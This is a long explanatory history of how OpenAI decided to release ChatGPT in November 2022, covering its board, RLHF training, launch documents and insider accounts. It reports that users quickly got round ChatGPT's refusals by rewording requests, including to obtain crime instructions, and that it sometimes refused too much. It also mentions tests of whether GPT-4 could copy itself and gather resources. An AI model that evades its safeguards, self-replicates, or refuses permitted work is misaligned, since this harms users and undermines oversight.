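# How OpenAI decided to release ChatGPT in November 2022

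## OpenAI's board, models and release practice before the launch

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed questions and requests in ordinary language. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, released it to the public on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", the company's label for an early version released to gather feedback, not as a finished product. About two weeks earlier, executives had told staff to prepare the release. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, wrote that more than a million people tried it in the first five days.

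Unusually for a technology company, OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit, whose directors were responsible for its mission first and investors' returns second. Some of the directors who did not work at OpenAI later said, in some cases under oath, that nobody had told them about ChatGPT before its release. Whether that was a serious lapse depends a good deal on the board's role and on how OpenAI had handled earlier releases.

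### A nonprofit in control of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Training large AI systems required far more money than donors were giving, so in March 2019 the laboratory created a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called the subsidiary a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of what they put in (100 times for the first round of investors), and anything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit.

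The nonprofit's board kept control of the company, whose first legal duty was to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that this duty came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors might conflict with the mission, such as decisions about payouts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in *Testimony of Sam Altman Before the US Senate* (2023) that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors".

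Microsoft was OpenAI's most important investor. It invested $1 billion in 2019 and became OpenAI's "preferred partner" for selling its technology. It also supplied the supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its models. Kahn revealed in January 2023 that Microsoft had since invested another $2 billion without announcing it, and Altman dated this second investment to 2021. Microsoft had therefore invested about $3 billion by the time of the launch, but it had no seat of its own on the nonprofit board. The terms that people usually quote, under which Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had its money back, come from a much larger deal in January 2023.

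### The nine directors

OpenAI's board had nine members in November 2022. Three were employees, and the other six were outside directors, who did not work for the company.

| Director | Occupation in November 2022 | Joined the board |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | 2015 |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI, chairman of the board | By the end of 2017 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | By the end of 2017 |
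| Reid Hoffman | Venture capitalist, co-founder of LinkedIn | March 2018 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora | April 2018 |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | 2018 |
| Shivon Zilis | Project director at Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company | 2019 or 2020 |
| Will Hurd | Former Republican congressman | May 2021 |
| Helen Toner | Director at a Georgetown University centre on security and technology | September 2021 |

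OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022, the annual filing that American charities make to the tax authorities, lists these nine. It counts nine voting directors on 31 December and classes six of them as independent. The filings also show that the same nine were on the board at the launch on 30 November. The returns include people who served for only part of a year, such as Holden Karnofsky, who left the board in autumn 2021 but still appears among the 2021 directors on ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page that collects the nonprofit's filings. The 2022 return lists no one who left during the year, and all nine were already listed for 2021. Loeber checked archived web pages and older filings for *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* and also found no change in 2022.

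"Independent" is a tax category that allows a fair number of ties. Hoffman's charitable foundation was an early investor in the company, and Hoffman also sat on Microsoft's board. Hurd and Zilis each received $75,000 during 2022 from organisations related to the nonprofit. The hours listed in the return may matter more, because a director who works three hours a week learns about a coming product mainly from colleagues. OpenAI reported that each outside director gave the nonprofit about three hours a week (McCauley gave a further three to related organisations), while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever each worked forty across the nonprofit and its affiliates.

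Three of the six, Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd, had left by the time the board dismissed Altman in November 2023.

No known rule in force in November 2022 required management to get the board's approval for a release, or even to tell the board that one was coming. In 2019, OpenAI had set out who controlled the company, who could hold a stake in it and who could vote on payouts, but not who approved releases. It then described itself as "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", so a release rule would have had little to cover. By 2022 it was selling access to several models, but its published rules still didn't say who approved releases.

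The earliest published rule giving the board power to block a release dates from December 2023, a year after the launch and a month after Altman's dismissal. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023), new guidelines let the directors hold back a model even when the company's leadership had judged it safe. A private resolution or custom may have given the board this power earlier. Its general control over the company also allowed it to object to any release, but only if it knew about the release in time.

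### How a language model becomes a chatbot

ChatGPT grew out of work that OpenAI had been doing publicly for some time. A language model is a large neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, which engineers train to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion of these numbers. A model with only this training continues the text it is given, so it may well reply to a question with four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Kahn reported that OpenAI found it tricky to get GPT-3 to produce what a user wanted.

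The remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which in its standard form goes like this:

1. People write good answers to a set of sample requests, and engineers train the model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to the same request, and people rank them from best to worst. Engineers use the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
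3. The language model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In the second step, if the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2.2 points gives A about a 90% chance. The third step normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the model of step one, because a model trained only to raise the score will find strange answers that score well but that people don't like.

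Engineers build a chatbot by doing all this with conversations instead of single requests. Most of the system's knowledge still comes from the original training on text, and RLHF mostly changes which of many possible replies it gives. Because raters can mark down abusive or dangerous replies as well as useless ones, RLHF makes a product more pleasant and somewhat safer. Its built-in weakness is that the model learns to produce replies that raters approve of, and raters sometimes approve of false ones.

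In March 2022 OpenAI offered developers the first models of the generation after GPT-3, a family it later named GPT-3.5. On 28 November it announced another member, text-davinci-003. The data company Scale, quoted in VentureBeat (2022), explained that the previous version had learned by imitating human-written demonstrations and highly rated samples, while the new one had been trained with RLHF proper. OpenAI released ChatGPT, from the same family, on 30 November.

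By the day of the launch, developers had been able to use GPT-3.5 models for more than eight months. ChatGPT gave the public a version tuned for conversation, on a free web page, with no programming needed. The step could reasonably seem small to anyone judging it by the underlying model's ability, but it greatly increased the number of people who could use such a model. Much of the later argument over the launch depends on whether one judges it by the model's ability or by the number of people who gained access.

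OpenAI also had a stronger model than ChatGPT. It had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and was testing it that autumn. VentureBeat noted that rumours about GPT-4 were circulating at a big research conference in New Orleans the week ChatGPT launched. Kahn described it as still in beta testing in late January, and OpenAI released it in March 2023. OpenAI (2023) described the testing in a submission to the British government's AI Safety Summit. Outside experts checked whether GPT-4 would help someone develop nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons, or carry out cyberattacks. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, checked whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources on their own, and found them ineffective at it.

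### Earlier releases

OpenAI called its general approach "iterative deployment". It would release a series of systems to the public, each somewhat more capable than the last, and learn from how people used them. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, defended the policy to Kahn with examples from GPT-3. OpenAI had not foreseen that writing software would be among the model's most popular uses. It had feared political disinformation most, but the most common abuse was advertising spam. Murati also argued that powerful AI would be less of a shock to society if people used weaker versions first. Kahn cited critics who compared the policy to handing out loaded guns to see whether anyone would fire them.

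The policy calls for early release but doesn't specify how many people should get a system at first. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI had been fairly careful about this. It opened GPT-3 to outsiders in June 2020 through an API, which lets a developer's software send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back. The model stays on those computers, and OpenAI can cut off anyone who misuses it. Developers had to join a waiting list until November 2021, and OpenAI reviewed their apps before the public could use them. Former employees told Kahn that OpenAI also kept the model behind an API to protect its intellectual property and revenue.

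DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, had a more elaborate release. OpenAI had outside experts probe it for possible harms and in April 2022 gave a small group of users a preview. With the preview it published a document on the system's risks and limits, the kind it now calls a system card. It let people in from a waiting list in stages over the summer and dropped the list at the end of September.

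OpenAI and a former employee disagree about how much the safety work governed that timetable. The former employee told Kahn that OpenAI had abandoned its limits on access as soon as two rivals, Midjourney and Stability AI, released their own image generators. OpenAI answered that it had widened access only after careful beta testing gave it confidence in its safety systems. The dates are consistent with both accounts, because by September the rivals' products were out and OpenAI had done nearly six months of testing.

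The wait between first outside access and open sign-up was getting shorter. It lasted about seventeen months for GPT-3 and fewer than six for DALL-E 2, and ChatGPT had no waiting list. OpenAI also released ChatGPT without a system card. By its own count, the company had published only two before July 2023, one for DALL-E 2 and one for GPT-4. One fair defence of the launch is that GPT-3.5 had already had a staged release among developers from March 2022 onwards.

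### The Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board, a joint panel of OpenAI and Microsoft that was separate from OpenAI's nonprofit board, formally reviewed releases. Microsoft (2023) wrote in its submission to the British summit that the two companies had set up the panel's procedures in 2021, well before any regulator asked for them. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one had to go through review before its first release or its later use in a product. Staff then prepared a detailed file on the model's risks, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. The file included the results of adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

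By OpenAI's account the panel approved decisions by either company to deploy such models, and had no part in earlier decisions about whether to train them. OpenAI did not mention any duty on the panel to keep the nonprofit's directors informed. (Whether OpenAI always respected the panel's role later became a dispute of its own.)

The two submissions differ on how much the panel had done by October 2023. Microsoft wrote that it had reviewed "several frontier models, including GPT-4", whereas OpenAI called GPT-4 "the first eligible deployment". Both can be true if the other models came after GPT-4. If OpenAI's phrase is accurate, ChatGPT cannot have been eligible, since it came out more than three months before GPT-4. OpenAI wrote this nearly a year after ChatGPT's launch and did not disclose the threshold, so outsiders cannot check whether GPT-3.5 fell below it. But ChatGPT's ineligibility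 would fit the logic of the arrangement, because reviews were triggered by a model's capability, and a launch that opened a familiar class of model to everybody could therefore go ahead without one.

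## What OpenAI published on launch day and how the safeguards held up

Most accounts of the launch were written after ChatGPT became famous. OpenAI's announcements of 30 November 2022, a blog post and a short Twitter thread by Altman, were written before anyone knew how many people would use it. They are good evidence of what OpenAI was willing to tell users about the risks, but because they are publicity, they are much weaker evidence of how it decided to release ChatGPT.

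### The launch post

OpenAI's launch post, now titled *Introducing ChatGPT* (2022), was originally called "ChatGPT: Optimizing Language Models for Dialogue". OpenAI (2023) still listed it under that title in a blog index archived in January 2023. The surviving full copies date from after the launch, but VentureBeat quoted the passages on limitations and filtering on launch day, and the summary of the rest in The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* also matches them.

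OpenAI said in one sentence that it was releasing ChatGPT to get users' feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. ChatGPT would be free "during the research preview", but OpenAI didn't say how long the preview would last or what would end it.

OpenAI adapted the usual RLHF steps to conversation. Human trainers wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI converted the data behind InstructGPT, its earlier instruction-following model, into dialogues and mixed it with the new ones. Trainers also ranked alternative versions of randomly chosen chatbot messages. The post does not include the number of trainers, conversations or rounds.

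One group of sample dialogues showed everyday uses, such as debugging code and writing a note to a new neighbour. The other compared ChatGPT's answers with InstructGPT's to "demonstrate safety mitigations". When asked how to bully someone, InstructGPT offered suggestions, while ChatGPT declined and recommended kindness. When asked about Christopher Columbus's supposed arrival in America in 2015, InstructGPT answered as if it had happened, while ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506.

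OpenAI presumably chose samples that made ChatGPT look good, but they still contain mistakes. ChatGPT suggested that Columbus would be shocked to find the Americas already inhabited, although he had met the inhabitants in 1492. It gave its inability to browse the internet as one reason for declining to write a gory story, although making up a story doesn't require browsing. In a dialogue about Fermat's little theorem, a number theory result used in encryption, it claimed that the theorem provides a way to generate a private key from a public key, and that this is essential for security. Such systems are secure only if outsiders can't do that. OpenAI flagged none of these errors. They are small, but they illustrate the first limitation on OpenAI's own list, which is answers that sound plausible but are wrong.

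OpenAI gave three reasons why this was hard to fix:

- During reinforcement learning there was no "source of truth", only the raters' preferences.
- Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly.
- Imitating human answers could mislead the model, because the right answer depends on what the model knows. A trainer who knows a fact will state it, and a model that lacks the fact may learn to state things with the same confidence.

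The other admitted faults were wordiness, sensitivity to small changes in phrasing, and a habit of guessing what an ambiguous question meant when it would be better to ask. (The last is a little awkward, since OpenAI had introduced its very first sample as a case of ChatGPT asking clarifying questions.)

ChatGPT had two safeguards against harmful text. The first was RLHF training, which made the model more likely to refuse certain requests. The second was the Moderation API, a separate automatic filter that could warn about or block some types of unsafe content. OpenAI expected the filter to miss some unsafe text and block some harmless text. Toward the end of the launch post, it also wrote that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions or exhibit biased behavior", but it did not say how large the problem was.

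OpenAI called the release the latest step in its iterative deployment of "increasingly safe and useful AI systems". It said that RLHF had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful output, though it gave no figure, and that experience with GPT-3 and Codex, its code-writing model, had shaped the safeguards. Users could report bad answers and filter mistakes through the chat page, and a feedback contest offered up to $500 in credits for OpenAI's paid services. OpenAI was particularly interested in unintended harm that could arise in ordinary use, and it planned to apply the lessons to more capable systems.

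Altman's thread was shorter and vaguer. Willison (2025) reproduced part of it on the launch's third anniversary. Altman predicted that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal", and described ChatGPT as an early demo with many limitations, "very much a research release". The Decoder quoted another tweet from the thread, in which Altman suggested that such interfaces were probably the next best thing until people could connect their brains to computers. The thread opened with "today we launched ChatGPT", and neither document identifies who made the decision more specifically than that "we".

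### Missing from the documents

Neither the post nor the quoted tweets include or link to a system card. OpenAI probably didn't publish safety material for ChatGPT separately either. As of 12 January 2023, its blog index listed several posts about DALL-E 2's release and safety, including one on filtering its training data and one on reducing bias, but only the launch post for ChatGPT. OpenAI had also called DALL-E 2's restricted early release a "research preview", so the label didn't indicate how many people would get access.

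Test results are missing too. The three comparisons with InstructGPT are illustrations, and nobody can work out a failure rate from three hand-picked dialogues.

The post doesn't name a decision-maker either. Its listed author is "OpenAI". Later copies end with a list of 87 contributors, which includes Brockman, the chairman of the nonprofit board, but no other director, including Altman and Sutskever. The list is good evidence that one director took part in the work, but it doesn't show who approved the release because it has no separate entry for the people who made that decision.

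OpenAI set no limit on the number of users, and anyone with an account could use ChatGPT. By mid-December, it was testing a limit on how many messages some users could send each day, according to the release notes in Windows Central's *ChatGPT just got an update that makes its responses more accurate*. OpenAI cited the quality of the service as its reason.

OpenAI named no conditions under which it would withdraw ChatGPT or close it to new users. It promised regular model updates, a way to fix problems while the system stayed open.

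None of these gaps proves that the missing material didn't exist inside the company. In February 2023, OpenAI published part of its instructions to the people who rated ChatGPT's answers. Boucher (2023), in *Response to OpenAI's How AI Systems Should Behave, Who Gets To Decide*, noted that the document was dated July 2022. OpenAI therefore had written rules on at least some sensitive topics four months before the launch, but published none of them with the launch post. It may also have had test reports, a risk memo or a sign-off form. It is just as easy to read too much into OpenAI's use of "we", which can hide how little some employees knew. According to later reporting quoted by Willison (2023), some employees in safety roles didn't even realise the launch had happened.

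### The GPT-4 system card

OpenAI chose to publish much more with its next big release, GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 alongside the *GPT-4 System Card*.

| | ChatGPT launch documents, November 2022 | GPT-4 system card, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | None mentioned | More than 50 experts |
| Time spent on safety work | Not given | Six months |
| Measured safety results | None | Several, with GPT-3.5 for comparison |
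| Who approved the release | Not named | Not named |
| Conditions for withdrawal | None | None |

Besides weapons and cybersecurity, the outside experts covered fields such as law and healthcare, and OpenAI used their findings to decide what to measure and fix. By OpenAI's measurements, the finished GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. On a standard set of text fragments meant to provoke abusive language, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also scored higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding invented facts, by 19 percentage points in open-ended answers and 29 points when it had to stick to a text the user supplied.

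These figures give outsiders only a rough idea of how the models behind ChatGPT performed. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT several times by March, so the GPT-3.5 models in the comparisons may differ from the one released in November. The 82% is also a relative figure, so readers can't work out either model's actual failure rate from it.

A company that matches its precautions to a model's abilities would do more for GPT-4 than for ChatGPT, whose model came from a family that developers already knew. But OpenAI must have known how to do more for ChatGPT, because it had begun recruiting outside testers for GPT-4 in August 2022 and was already putting that model through a far more thorough process when it released ChatGPT in November with a page of caveats. OpenAI appears to have published less about ChatGPT because it judged that GPT-4 needed the more thorough process, and it seems to have given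 little weight to the size of the audience.

In OpenAI's favour, the card also reports that the company trained GPT-4 to make fewer false statements partly with real ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as inaccurate. OpenAI therefore did use the research preview for its stated purpose of collecting feedback for later systems.

OpenAI worried that releasing GPT-4 would push rivals to rush and lower their safety standards, so it asked skilled forecasters which choices would reduce that risk. They favoured waiting another six months and publicising the release more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI added that it had learned from "recent deployments" that a quiet announcement may do little to help when the public can easily use a new ability. It didn't name the deployments, but ChatGPT is the obvious candidate, since OpenAI announced it in a low-key blog post and it still drew an enormous audience.

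### The first weeks of use

The clearest early failure came from people using ChatGPT more or less as intended. On 5 December, five days after the launch, moderators banned answers written with ChatGPT from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions and volunteers check the quality of the answers. Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* reports their explanation that the average rate of correct answers was "too low" and that the wrong ones typically looked as though they might be good.

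Programmers had always posted some wrong answers, but ChatGPT made convincing ones easier to produce. Stack Overflow's moderators explained that people without the expertise to check ChatGPT's answers were posting them by the thousand, and that it often took a careful reading by an expert to see what was wrong. One commenter described long-standing members who had previously written only a few answers and were now posting more than fifty in less than a day. The moderators who were around that weekend imposed the ban as a temporary measure. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) shows that it was still in force in July 2026.

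The moderators doing the cleanup published no error rate and couldn't always tell which answers came from ChatGPT. Their account doesn't measure the problem, but it is strong evidence of a harm that the launch post didn't cover. OpenAI had warned users about false answers and given them a way to report them. But somebody who pasted an answer into Stack Overflow without checking it wouldn't have known of an error to report, and the programmer who then relied on it might never have opened ChatGPT. Altman repeated the warning in December, when, according to Fortune (2023), he called the chatbot "incredibly limited" and told people not to rely on it for anything important.

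Biased output appeared within days. Steven Piantadosi, who studies language and computation at the University of California, Berkeley, got ChatGPT to write a program that rated only white or Asian men as good scientists. *OpenAI Chatbot Spits Out Biased Musings, Despite Guardrails* (Alba, 2022) reported that Altman advised users to give such answers a "thumbs down" to help the system improve. Piantadosi objected that this left users to fix a problem that required a serious look at the model's design, training data and goals. By the time Alba's article came out, OpenAI had changed ChatGPT to reject the request.

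Both of them had a point. Iterative deployment is supposed to produce quick repairs like this one, and a small private trial might not have turned up that particular request. But Piantadosi looked for a simple demonstration of bias and found one almost at once, which suggests that modest outside testing before the launch would have found plenty of problems. He told The Daily Beast that the protections seemed "pretty easily bypassed", though the chatbot didn't give the same answer every time (*OpenAI's Impressive New Chatbot Isn't Immune to Racism*, 2022). A notice on OpenAI's website warned of offensive or biased content and mentioned "safeguards" without specifying them.

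The refusals were also easy to get around. Vice reported that social media users were doing it within hours of the launch, and its own reporters obtained instructions for crimes that the chatbot had refused to give when they asked directly. The newsletter The Batch described the same pattern in *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, with ChatGPT refusing blunt requests but answering less direct versions of them. This is hardly surprising, since OpenAI had admitted in its launch post that a slight change of wording could turn "I don't know" into a correct answer. RLHF also teaches refusals by example, so a request that looks unlike the examples may not trigger one.

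OpenAI could reply that it had asked mainly about harm in ordinary use, and that people who set out to trick a chatbot are a separate problem. That is a reasonable research priority but a weaker defence of the safeguards, because someone who wants help with a crime won't stop at the first refusal. Still, these reports show only that people could get round the safeguards. How often anyone did so to cause harm, and whether the answers gave them anything they couldn't have found elsewhere, remains unclear from the reports.

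Other users complained instead that ChatGPT refused too much. On 15 December, OpenAI said in release notes, which Windows Central reprinted, that ChatGPT was now "less likely to refuse to answer questions". American conservatives also complained that it avoided some political subjects and leaned left on others. Semafor's *How ChatGPT inadvertently learned to avoid talking about Trump* attributed this to unintentional bias, some of it from the internet text in the training data.

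In February 2023, eleven weeks after the launch, OpenAI conceded much of this. In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), it wrote that many of the complaints about biased or offensive answers were valid, and that ChatGPT sometimes refused when it shouldn't and sometimes failed to refuse when it should. It also said it was exploring audits of its safety work by outside organisations.

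## How the people involved describe the decision

OpenAI's launch documents attribute the release to an unspecified "we". Brockman told Kahn part of the story in January 2023, but Kevin Roose published the first detailed account of the final two weeks in The New York Times on 3 February 2023, relying on people who wouldn't give their names. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reprinted the whole column. OpenAI declined to comment and wouldn't make any employees available to Roose. Several employees later told the story under their own names, and Brockman was still adding to it in September 2026.

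The people involved all described the decision after ChatGPT had become famous, and people tend to embellish stories about unlikely successes when they retell them. None of these accounts quotes an email, memo or minutes in which somebody approves the launch.

### From shelved prototype to two-week deadline

People at OpenAI date the start of the project differently. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT*, which draws on interviews with four members of the team in late 2024, traces it to WebGPT, a December 2021 project that could search the internet and write answers. The team liked its conversational format and connected something similar to GPT-3.5. Kahn put the start in early 2022 and gave a research reason for it, which was that conversation supplies the steady stream of human reactions that reinforcement learning needs. Evan Morikawa, an engineering manager, told Gergely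 (2023), in *Inside OpenAI*, that development began in summer 2022, when a few engineers, designers and researchers "grabbed a room" with Brockman. The researchers probably had a working chatbot for some months before anyone tried to make it a product.

OpenAI showed a chatbot at Build, Microsoft's conference for developers, and got almost no reaction. Brockman told Kahn that test users didn't know what they were supposed to talk to it about. The team considered a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, argued for keeping it general. He seems to have lost the argument for a while, because "Altman and company" shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on specialist ones, according to a February 2023 Forbes article that Willison quoted. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman told Forbes in an interview for the article.

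The specialist chatbots did no better. OpenAI lacked the right data to train them, according to Kahn, and Forbes reported that they didn't catch on even inside the company. So OpenAI went back to the general chatbot, "almost as a Hail Mary", as Kahn put it after speaking to Brockman. (A Hail Mary is a long, desperate pass at the end of an American football game.)

Meanwhile the company was working towards GPT-4. Three people with inside knowledge told Roose that OpenAI planned to release it in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. In mid-November, an executive whom Roose didn't name told staff to release a free public chatbot called "Chat with GPT-3.5" in two weeks. The order confused some of them. Roose counted thirteen days from the order to the launch, which puts the order at about 17 November.

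Named employees have since confirmed much of this. Researchers Liam Fedus and Christina Kim told The Verge about the same two-week sprint, for which the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans. In July, OpenAI (2025) released a podcast episode with Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Turley confirmed the original name and said the team had shortened it in a late-night decision, roughly the night before the launch.

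Chen also told a story about the night before the launch, which he called "very famous" inside OpenAI. He remembered that Sutskever put ten hard questions to the model and found only about five of the answers acceptable, so there was "a real decision the night before" about whether to launch at all. Chen didn't say who made that decision or how close they came to cancelling. Ten questions is a small test, and Sutskever presumably chose them to be difficult. But if Chen's memory is right, on 29 November somebody could still have stopped the launch, despite the order in mid-November.

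| Date in 2022 | Event | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Researchers start building a chatbot | Reporting by Kahn, no source given |
| Summer | A small product team forms, with Brockman in it | Named (Morikawa) |
| Autumn | OpenAI shelves the chatbot in favour of specialist ones | Forbes, which had interviewed Brockman |
| About 17 November | An executive tells staff to release it within two weeks | Anonymous (Roose's sources), with named support for the two-week sprint (Fedus and Kim) |
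| About 29 November | The team shortens the name, and Sutskever tests the model | Named (Turley and Chen), from memory |
| 30 November | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Documentary (the launch post and Altman's thread) |

### Schulman or Altman

Fedus and Kim told The Verge that Schulman had "the deciding vote" in the argument over whether to release the chatbot or wait. The Verge also credited Schulman with "the final call" to launch on the last day of November. But according to a summary in Business Insider, The New York Times reported in December 2023 that Altman had approved the launch about two weeks beforehand. Roose's sources spoke of "top executives" who had changed their minds. A November 2025 Atlantic article, excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, describes Altman going ahead while some employees worried that the company was rushing out an unfinished product.

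These accounts probably describe the same decision as seen by people in different positions. Researchers on the team would have seen Schulman settle the argument about timing. Only Altman, as chief executive, could commit the whole company to a public release two weeks later, and The Verge reported that he and Schulman were both pushing for an early release. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an MIT Technology Review article (Heaven, 2023), Schulman says simply that "we decided to go ahead with the release". The "vote" seems to be a figure of speech, since nobody describes a ballot or a committee.

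Schulman may have been more consistent than Altman. If Forbes was right, Altman had helped shelve the same chatbot only weeks earlier, so he must have changed his mind between early autumn and mid-November.

The accounts include little about the other people involved. Brockman had worked with the product team since the summer, and Sutskever was testing the model on the last night before the release, so all three of the directors who worked at OpenAI knew it was coming. No one describes consulting the six outside directors. Murati, the chief technology officer, told Kahn that ChatGPT's popularity had surprised her, but none of the accounts covers her part in the decision.

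### Feedback, rivals and the calendar

Employees who speak under their own names mostly say OpenAI released ChatGPT to get feedback, the same reason given in the launch post. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that people inside the company also saw ChatGPT as a research preview. Turley said on the podcast that the team was "adamant" about getting feedback and data as quickly as possible, so it left out features, including saved conversation history, which was the first thing users asked for. Fedus and Kim say that Schulman and Altman both thought it important to get AI into people's hands quickly.

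Brockman gave a more practical reason in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published in September 2026. He had wanted OpenAI to gain experience running a language model for the public before releasing GPT-4, so that the infrastructure would be "battle-tested" when the more important model arrived.

The claim that OpenAI feared rivals comes mainly from anonymous sources. Roose's sources said some executives worried that other companies would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was out. They also said executives wanted feedback to improve GPT-4, so they presented competition as one motive among others. The Atlantic's 2025 article likewise attributed both motives to Altman. Forbes described a vaguer pressure from tools such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, which had set off rapid growth in AI products.

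Karen Hao, a journalist who has written a book about OpenAI, identified the feared rival as Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees. Executives had heard a rumour that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot. Hao reported that the rumour was unfounded, although Anthropic did have an unreleased chatbot, Claude. Executives could still have acted on a false rumour, so this doesn't weaken the case that competition drove the decision. But it makes the decision look worse, because OpenAI gave up testing time to beat a launch that wasn't imminent.

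Getting feedback and Brockman's infrastructure argument are both good reasons to release a GPT-3.5 chatbot before GPT-4, but not to do it in two weeks over a national holiday. Lessons for GPT-4 had to arrive while OpenAI could still use them, and it did use some. But feedback that started arriving in mid-December would have been almost as useful. A fear of being second explains the hurry much better.

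The approaching holidays may also explain the deadline. Andrew Mayne, who hosted the podcast and recalled attending an OpenAI meeting about the launch, said that anything that missed a certain point in November tended to slip to February. Turley called the holidays a "natural forcing function", though he thought OpenAI was more flexible about them than a big technology company. By February, GPT-4 would have been only weeks away, and a chatbot built on the older model would have had little point. The calendar could therefore have produced roughly the same deadline without any rumour, but it doesn't explain why a chatbot that OpenAI had shelved that autumn became urgent. The failure of the specialist bots left room for it, and fear of a rival is the best available explanation for the sudden reversal, although the evidence for it comes from people whom outsiders can't identify.

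According to the Atlantic article, OpenAI told its staff not to describe the release as a product launch. This is a little hard to reconcile with the competitive motive, because a company that wants to release something before its rivals normally wants people to notice. Perhaps executives hoped to be first without promising much, which would have been sensible given their low opinion of the chatbot.

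None of the insiders mentions money, but it may have been a motive. OpenAI was raising a very large investment round at the time, though it told Kahn the timing was coincidental. Documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which GeekWire reviewed in January 2026, make a financial motive more plausible. In notes from 2022, Murati wrote that the most-cited goal inside OpenAI that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's leaders considered this necessary to justify their next investment, of up to $10 billion.

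Still, a free chatbot released on 30 November was a poor way to raise revenue in 2022. Each conversation cost OpenAI a few cents, and Kahn saw documents projecting revenue of just under $30 million for the year, so the target was already far out of reach. A successful demonstration might have impressed an investor, but people at OpenAI did not expect a success, which makes that motive less likely.

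### Doubts about quality

Most of the doubts employees remember were about whether the chatbot was good enough. Some of Roose's sources thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring. Others had watched Meta's chatbot BlenderBot flop and Meta withdraw Galactica after three days. Kim and Fedus recalled colleagues who wanted to wait for something more polished, and there was an obvious case for waiting for GPT-4. Turley remembered people asking whether they could train a better model with two more weeks, and he was glad they hadn't tried.

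OpenAI's staff found it hard to judge ChatGPT partly because they had already seen GPT-4. Brockman told Stratechery that people at OpenAI always latch on to their newest model and then see only flaws in the one before. Chen made a similar point about how quickly people adapt to the systems they build. Both explanations are plausible, and they imply that the staff were badly placed to predict how the public would react.

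Accounts of the test users conflict. Brockman said in 2026 that OpenAI had about 200 testers and had to pay them to use the chatbot. The Verge described about 50 friends and relatives, whom Turley emailed individually every day. Fedus thought around 10% of this group, or about five people, used it daily. Two of them, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. Schulman told Heaven that beta testers had a positive impression of the product, and Fedus said the private beta had given the team confidence, but Brockman told Kahn that testers never really took to it.

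OpenAI may have had several groups of testers. A small minority of devoted users would also look like failure to someone who counted heads and like promise to someone who read the conversations. (Brockman came close to this himself when he said that there were signs of demand for anyone who dug into the details.)

No named employee in these interviews remembers arguing that ChatGPT was too dangerous to release. Kim recalled the team worrying that people would find problematic ways to use it, but she expected the public to respond with indifference or contempt. The absence of such an account may partly reflect whom the journalists spoke to. Nearly all the named interviewees helped build ChatGPT or run the company, and someone who had opposed the launch on safety grounds would be less likely to appear in a celebratory anniversary interview.

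### The safety checks

The best account of the safety work is Heaven's, because he interviewed Agarwal and Jan Leike, the head of OpenAI's alignment team, which tried to make AI systems do what their users want. Heaven wrote that the team prepared this release in the same way as earlier ones, because it thought the standard it had set for them was high enough. The people he interviewed described roughly these steps:

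- Employees sat down and tried to make the model misbehave, a practice known as red-teaming, and some outside groups did the same.
- Trusted users got early access and sent in their impressions.
- The team compared ChatGPT with existing models. In Schulman's words, "limited evaluations" suggested that it was a bit more factual and a bit safer.

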